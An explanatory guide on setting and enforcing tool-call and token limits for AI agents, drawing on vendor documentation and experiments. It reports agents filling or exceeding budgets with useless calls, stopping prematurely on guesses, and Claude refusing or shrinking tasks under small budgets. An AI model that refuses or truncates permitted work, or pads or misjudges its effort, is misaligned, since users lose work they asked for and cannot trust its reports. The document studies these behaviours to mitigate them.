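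A limit might protect a budget, a deadline, a reader's time or a small website that can't handle many searches. The company should decide which of these matters, because each needs a limit in a different unit. A limit on calls, for example, controls spending only loosely.

*Budget*, a guide to the software company Docker's agent harness, describes separate limits on dollars, tokens and working time. An operator can set any combination, and the run stops when it crosses any of them. Working time excludes the time a user spends reading and typing. A model with no listed price adds nothing to the dollar total, so an operator who uses one has to enter a price or limit tokens as well.

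If the company can't name anything the limit protects, it can leave the number out of the request. The agent may still overwork, so an unattended job needs an enforced cap in case it gets stuck. If someone is watching and can stop the run, the cap may be unnecessary.

### Choosing the size

The company can base the cap on runs with no stated limit. Suppose the runs that complete the supplier check take 14 calls on average, with a median of 12 and a 95th percentile of 31, so one run in twenty needs more than 31. The table shows the effect of three caps on 1,000 jobs that the agent can complete and 30 on which it gets stuck and continues until the harness stops it.

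| Cap | Completable jobs cut short | Calls spent on the 30 stuck jobs | Calls on the 1,000 completable jobs if the agent always fills the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | About 500 | 360 | 12,000 |
| 31 | About 50 | 930 | 31,000 |
| 100 | Almost none | 3,000 | 100,000 |

A cap at the median is too low because it interrupts half of the jobs. Raising the cap from 31 to 100 lets about 50 more jobs finish and adds 2,070 calls on the stuck ones. At 2 cents per call, the calls on stuck jobs cost 83 cents for each additional job finished, plus the cost of the calls that job itself still needs. If a completed check is worth $5, the higher cap is good value.

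If the agent fills its limit, the completable jobs would use 100,000 calls instead of about 14,000, which adds $1,720 to the bill. A cap of 100 therefore suits an agent that tests have shown doesn't fill its limit, or one that doesn't know the cap. Otherwise a cap of 31 is safer, and a person can deal with the interrupted jobs.

Anthropic recommends starting its task budgets higher, at the 99th percentile of use without a budget, and then testing larger and smaller values. Measuring either percentile takes many runs. With 20 runs, there is a 36 per cent chance that none exceeds the true 95th percentile. It takes 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance that at least one does, and 299 runs to have the same chance for the 99th percentile.

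These percentiles also measure what the agent used, which may be more than it needed. If the log of a 31-call run shows that the agent had every certificate by call 15, the company should improve the finishing condition and measure again before it sets a cap.

### Deciding whether to tell the agent

An agent that knows its limit can deliver something before the harness cuts it off, but it may also keep working until it reaches the limit. When Zhang and colleagues told small models their budget, Llama-3.1-8B gave far more answers and Qwen2.5-7B made many more useless calls.

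Whether to state the cap depends on how often each effect occurs. Suppose the company enforces a cap of 31, and stating it would produce a usable partial report for 40 of the 50 interrupted jobs. If stating the cap also adds five calls to each of the other 950 jobs, the extra calls cost $95, or about $2.38 per partial report. If it adds only one call to each, each partial report costs about 48 cents. The company can estimate both effects by running the same jobs with the cap stated and unstated.

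Keeping the limit unstated is safer when the work survives an interruption. An interrupted coding agent leaves its edited files behind, while a research agent that writes its report at the end may leave nothing. The company could reduce that risk by asking the agent to save each supplier's result immediately.

Another option is to leave the number out of the request and have the harness tell the agent near the end to stop searching and report. The agent then has no number to aim for when it plans the work, and it can still deliver a report as long as the harness does this early enough for it to finish.

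### Writing the finishing condition separately

Besides the limit, the request needs a completion criterion that another person could check. "Be thorough" isn't one, because an agent can always search a little more. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, a guide to long jobs for the company's coding agent, recommends writing "auditable completion criteria". For the supplier check, the criterion could be an entry for each supplier in the certifying body's register.

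OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, written for a model from 2025, gives sample stopping criteria for an agent gathering information before it edits code. The agent should stop when it can name the exact content to change, or when about 70 per cent of the top results point to the same area. The first criterion is easier to check, because the second requires the agent to judge what counts as the same area.

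The condition should also cover failed searches. If a supplier has no certificate, an agent told to stop only when it finds one may keep searching until it reaches the limit.

The company then has to choose either the agent or a program to check whether the condition is met. The agent can judge almost any kind of work, but it may judge badly or fail to act on its judgement. A program is more reliable when it can measure the result, for example by running tests or checking that a register entry exists. A program can also enforce a stopping rule, as the harness did when it removed the search tool after five useless results in a row.

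### One request before and after

The company's original request might read:

> Check whether the five suppliers on the attached list hold a valid safety certificate. Be thorough. You have up to 100 tool calls.

This version has a stopping condition and a smaller limit:

> Check whether the five suppliers on the attached list hold a valid safety certificate. For each one, give the expiry date and a link to its entry in the certifying body's register. A supplier is finished when you have found its entry, or when you have searched the register by company name and by company number and found nothing. If both searches find nothing, write "no certificate found". If the register is unavailable, write "not checked". Stop and report as soon as all five are finished. Make at most 31 tool calls. This is a ceiling to control cost, and you may stop well before it. If you reach it, report what you have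 and list the unfinished suppliers.

The harness should refuse the 32nd call but still let the agent write its report. If the harness counts the report as an action, the agent has to reserve one action for it.

The company could add that most lists need about 12 calls. That would tell the agent more about the job's size than the ceiling does, but it would also be a second number to aim for. If the finishing condition is clear, the agent probably doesn't need the estimate.

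Experiments support some parts of this request better than others.

| Part | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A written condition for stopping | Tested, with mixed results. Two of the four open models that Zhang and colleagues told to stop after five useless results partly followed the rule. |
| Acceptable ways to report failure | Tested in a similar form. Far fewer coding agents ran to the limit when Chen and colleagues gave them a way to hand over blocked tasks. |
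| "At most" | Tested for length of text. In *LIFEBENCH*, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote much less under "at most" than under "equal to". |
| An enforced cap | Tested. In the experiment by Nabi and colleagues, a tight cap saved tokens but reduced the number of working repairs. |
| A cap based on earlier runs | Sensible practice |
| The reason for the limit | Sensible practice |
| Permission to stop early after succeeding | Sensible practice |

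The parts may also work differently when combined, so the company should compare the two requests on the same lists before adopting the new one. It should also test the new wording with the old limit of 100, or it won't know whether the wording or the smaller number made the difference.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell developers

The two companies offer several ways to limit an agent's work, and most of them enforce nothing.

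| Setting | What the model sees | What the service enforces |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tool-call budget in the prompt | The number, as the developer wrote it | Nothing |
| OpenAI: reasoning effort | No amount, but the setting affects how hard it thinks and how readily it calls tools | No total |
| Anthropic: task budget | A running countdown of tokens | Nothing |
| Anthropic: effort | No amount, but the setting affects how thoroughly it reasons at each step | No total |
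| Anthropic: `max_tokens` | No countdown | A maximum on the tokens generated in each request |

In its GPT-5 guide, OpenAI suggests that developers who want less searching lower the effort setting or define stopping criteria. A fixed budget is the strictest option. The sample prompt allows "an absolute maximum of 2 tool calls" and lets the model answer "even if it might not be fully correct". If the model needs longer, it should report its findings and let the user decide whether to continue. With a limit this low, the agent has few calls to use up, and the main risk is a wrong answer.

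According to the same guide, Cursor, which makes a code editor, told the model to be thorough in a prompt section labelled "maximize_context_understanding". On small tasks, GPT-5 often searched repeatedly when it already knew enough. Cursor removed "maximize" from the label and softened the text, and says that the model then made better decisions about when to search. The guide gives no figures, but Cursor's experience is a good reason to remove "Be thorough" from the supplier request.

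OpenAI's newer guide, *Using GPT-6*, doesn't include a tool-call budget in its suggested prompts and gives more attention to the finishing condition. GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, can run broader tests than a small code change needs. OpenAI suggests telling it to complete the required checks, then test further only if there are new changes, failures or unresolved concerns.

Another suggested prompt tells the model not to settle for a partial solution "to save time, effort or tokens". Developers who paste this next to a budget give the model contradictory instructions. OpenAI warns that Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in files such as `AGENTS.md`, which coding agents read along with the request. If such a file contains an old instruction to search exhaustively, it could undermine a carefully worded limit.

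Anthropic presents effort and task budgets as complementary. Effort controls how deeply Claude reasons at each step, and the budget controls how much work it does in total. Only Claude receives the countdown of remaining tokens, so the developer has to add up the tokens separately. If the developer passes on a reduced balance while also resending the whole conversation, the countdown falls too fast and Claude finishes early.

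A budget that is plainly too small can make Claude refuse the task, reduce its scope or stop partway. Anthropic gives the example of 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, and advises developers who see unexpected refusals to raise the budget before changing anything else. Its guide has no figures on whether a generous budget makes Claude use more tokens, so a developer who starts at the 99th percentile would need to check whether token use rises on easy tasks.

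Anthropic, which runs the service, calls the task budget advisory, so developers shouldn't rely on it to cap the total number of tokens. Docker's *Anthropic*, a page on running Claude in Docker's harness, nevertheless states that the budget "caps" the total. The `max_tokens` setting is enforced, but it applies to each request separately, so an agent that makes ten requests with a `max_tokens` of 128,000 could generate 1.28 million tokens. The harness has to enforce any firm limit on the whole job.

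### Limits built into the harness

Docker checks its budgets between turns, so a run can exceed its limit by the cost of the turn in progress. In the guide's example, a run with a limit of $0.0300 stops at $0.0312. Docker recommends setting the limit a little below the most the operator can afford to spend. Agents that use the same named budget share one total, so a main agent can't multiply that budget by starting more sub-agents.

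When a run crosses a limit, Docker's harness records the reason separately from an ordinary finish, so anyone reading the log can tell an interrupted job from a completed one. The guide describes a live display of spending for the user but no warning to the agent, so the operator may need to add one.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a goal mode that shows the model the elapsed time, the total token budget, and the tokens used and remaining, according to the independent blog post *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026). If the budget runs out, the harness prompts the model to wrap up and summarize. The final record shows whether the agent achieved the goal, was blocked by an outside obstacle, or ran out of budget.

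*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents, built at Meta, in which a model called the controller assigns work to other models. In the simpler agent, the prompt states the total number of model calls allowed. After each tenth of that total, the harness reports how many calls the agent has used and how many remain. At 90 per cent, it sends a message beginning "FINISH NOW". If the agent does not submit its best answer on that turn, the harness submits the most recent piece of work, which may not be the best.

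The researchers tested both agents on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent rebuilds a program from its documentation and behaviour. With GPT-5.5 and an allowance of 1,200 calls, the simpler agent used about 18 per cent. The more elaborate one, which assesses its progress in several stages, used between 89 and 101 per cent with the three models tested. Both received information about the budget and could stop early, so agents don't always fill a stated limit.

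The elaborate agent's prompt may explain part of the difference. While budget remains, it tells the controller to continue if another assignment would "add more than nothing". Because this rule ignores the cost of calls, an agent that follows it will usually work until the budget is nearly gone. That is reasonable in a test of best performance, and with GPT-5.5 the elaborate agent passed 71.5 per cent of the hidden tests on average, compared with 63.7 per cent for the simpler one. A company that pays for each call should change the rule before using the prompt. The agents also differed in memory and planning, so the experiment doesn't show how much the wording mattered.

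Even the simpler agent sometimes made many more calls when its limit rose. With Claude Opus 4.8, it made 376 calls under a limit of 400 and 768 under a limit of 1,200, an elasticity of 0.65. Its score rose only from 62.7 to 65.3 per cent, and it did best with a limit of 800. The limit of 400 probably cut some work short, so not all of the extra calls came from the agent expanding its work to fill the limit.

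*Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that ends the work when a program confirms that the result meets the requirements. The agent designs a building's structure, and a physics engine calculates whether the design meets the wind and earthquake codes. In each round, a program looks for the smallest columns that make the design comply. If it finds them, the run ends with a pass. If even the largest columns fail, the language model changes something else, such as adding a wall, and a new round begins. If no design has passed after three rounds or 15 evaluations, the run ends as "escalated", meaning that the available changes weren't enough.

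A successful round takes at most nine evaluations, and a round in which the largest columns fail takes one. Two failures followed by a success would need at most 11, four below the limit of 15. The agent has no reason to use the remaining four, because the run ends once the program has found and confirmed the smallest compliant columns. When the researchers had a language model judge the designs instead of the physics engine, 58.43 per cent of the accepted designs broke the codes. This is a strong argument for letting a program decide when a job is finished, but only if a program can calculate the job's requirements.

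### Reviewing a finished run

A reviewer can begin by comparing the answer the agent delivered with the one it could have given before using the last third of its tokens. Counting calls is a poor way to find that point, because the agent rereads earlier results with each call. If 30 calls each add the same amount of text, the last ten account for 55 per cent of the result text the agent reads, and the last third of the reading falls in about the last six calls.

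The late work may have corrected an expiry date, confirmed one from a new source or repeated earlier searches. A correction justifies the extra work if the date matters. A confirmation may too, but a third confirmation of the same date probably doesn't.

Dahal and colleagues distinguish whether a correct answer appeared anywhere in the run from whether the agent submitted it. If the correct date appeared at call 9 and the agent reported a different one, a higher limit won't fix the problem. In a preliminary look at chess runs, they found cases where further checking unsettled an answer that was already correct.

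Next, the reviewer should find where the agent judged the work complete. Suppose the log shows that the agent judged all five suppliers finished at call 12, then made 19 more calls. Repeating the job several times without telling the agent the limit would show whether the limit or the agent's stopping rule caused the extra calls.

The reviewer should still check the work at call 12, because agents can be poor judges of their own answers. In a study by Dahal and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote mathematical proofs and rated its confidence in them. It rated a correct proof above an incorrect one only 55 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The controller, which assessed the proofs separately, did so 88 per cent of the time. The gap was smaller with other models.

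An agent is right to stop early if the work meets the finishing condition, however much of the limit remains. These invented runs of the supplier check show how a reviewer might judge different endings.

| Calls used | State of the work | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 31 | Register entries for all five | Sound early stop |
| 9 of 31 | Entries for three, and a guess that the other two are certified | Premature stop |
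| 14 of 31 | Entries for four, and both register searches empty for the fifth | Sound early stop |
| 31 of 31 | All five finished at call 12, then repeated searches | Filling or overworking |
| 31 of 31 | Entries for four, with useful results until the end | Limit too low |

For open-ended work, the finishing condition may not show whether an agent stopped too soon. The reviewer can then take a sample of runs that stopped below the ceiling, restart each from where it ended and require ten more calls. If none of 30 restarted runs produces a better answer, the true share that would have improved is probably below 10 per cent. If several do, the company should tighten the finishing condition rather than raise the ceiling, because those runs ended with calls to spare.
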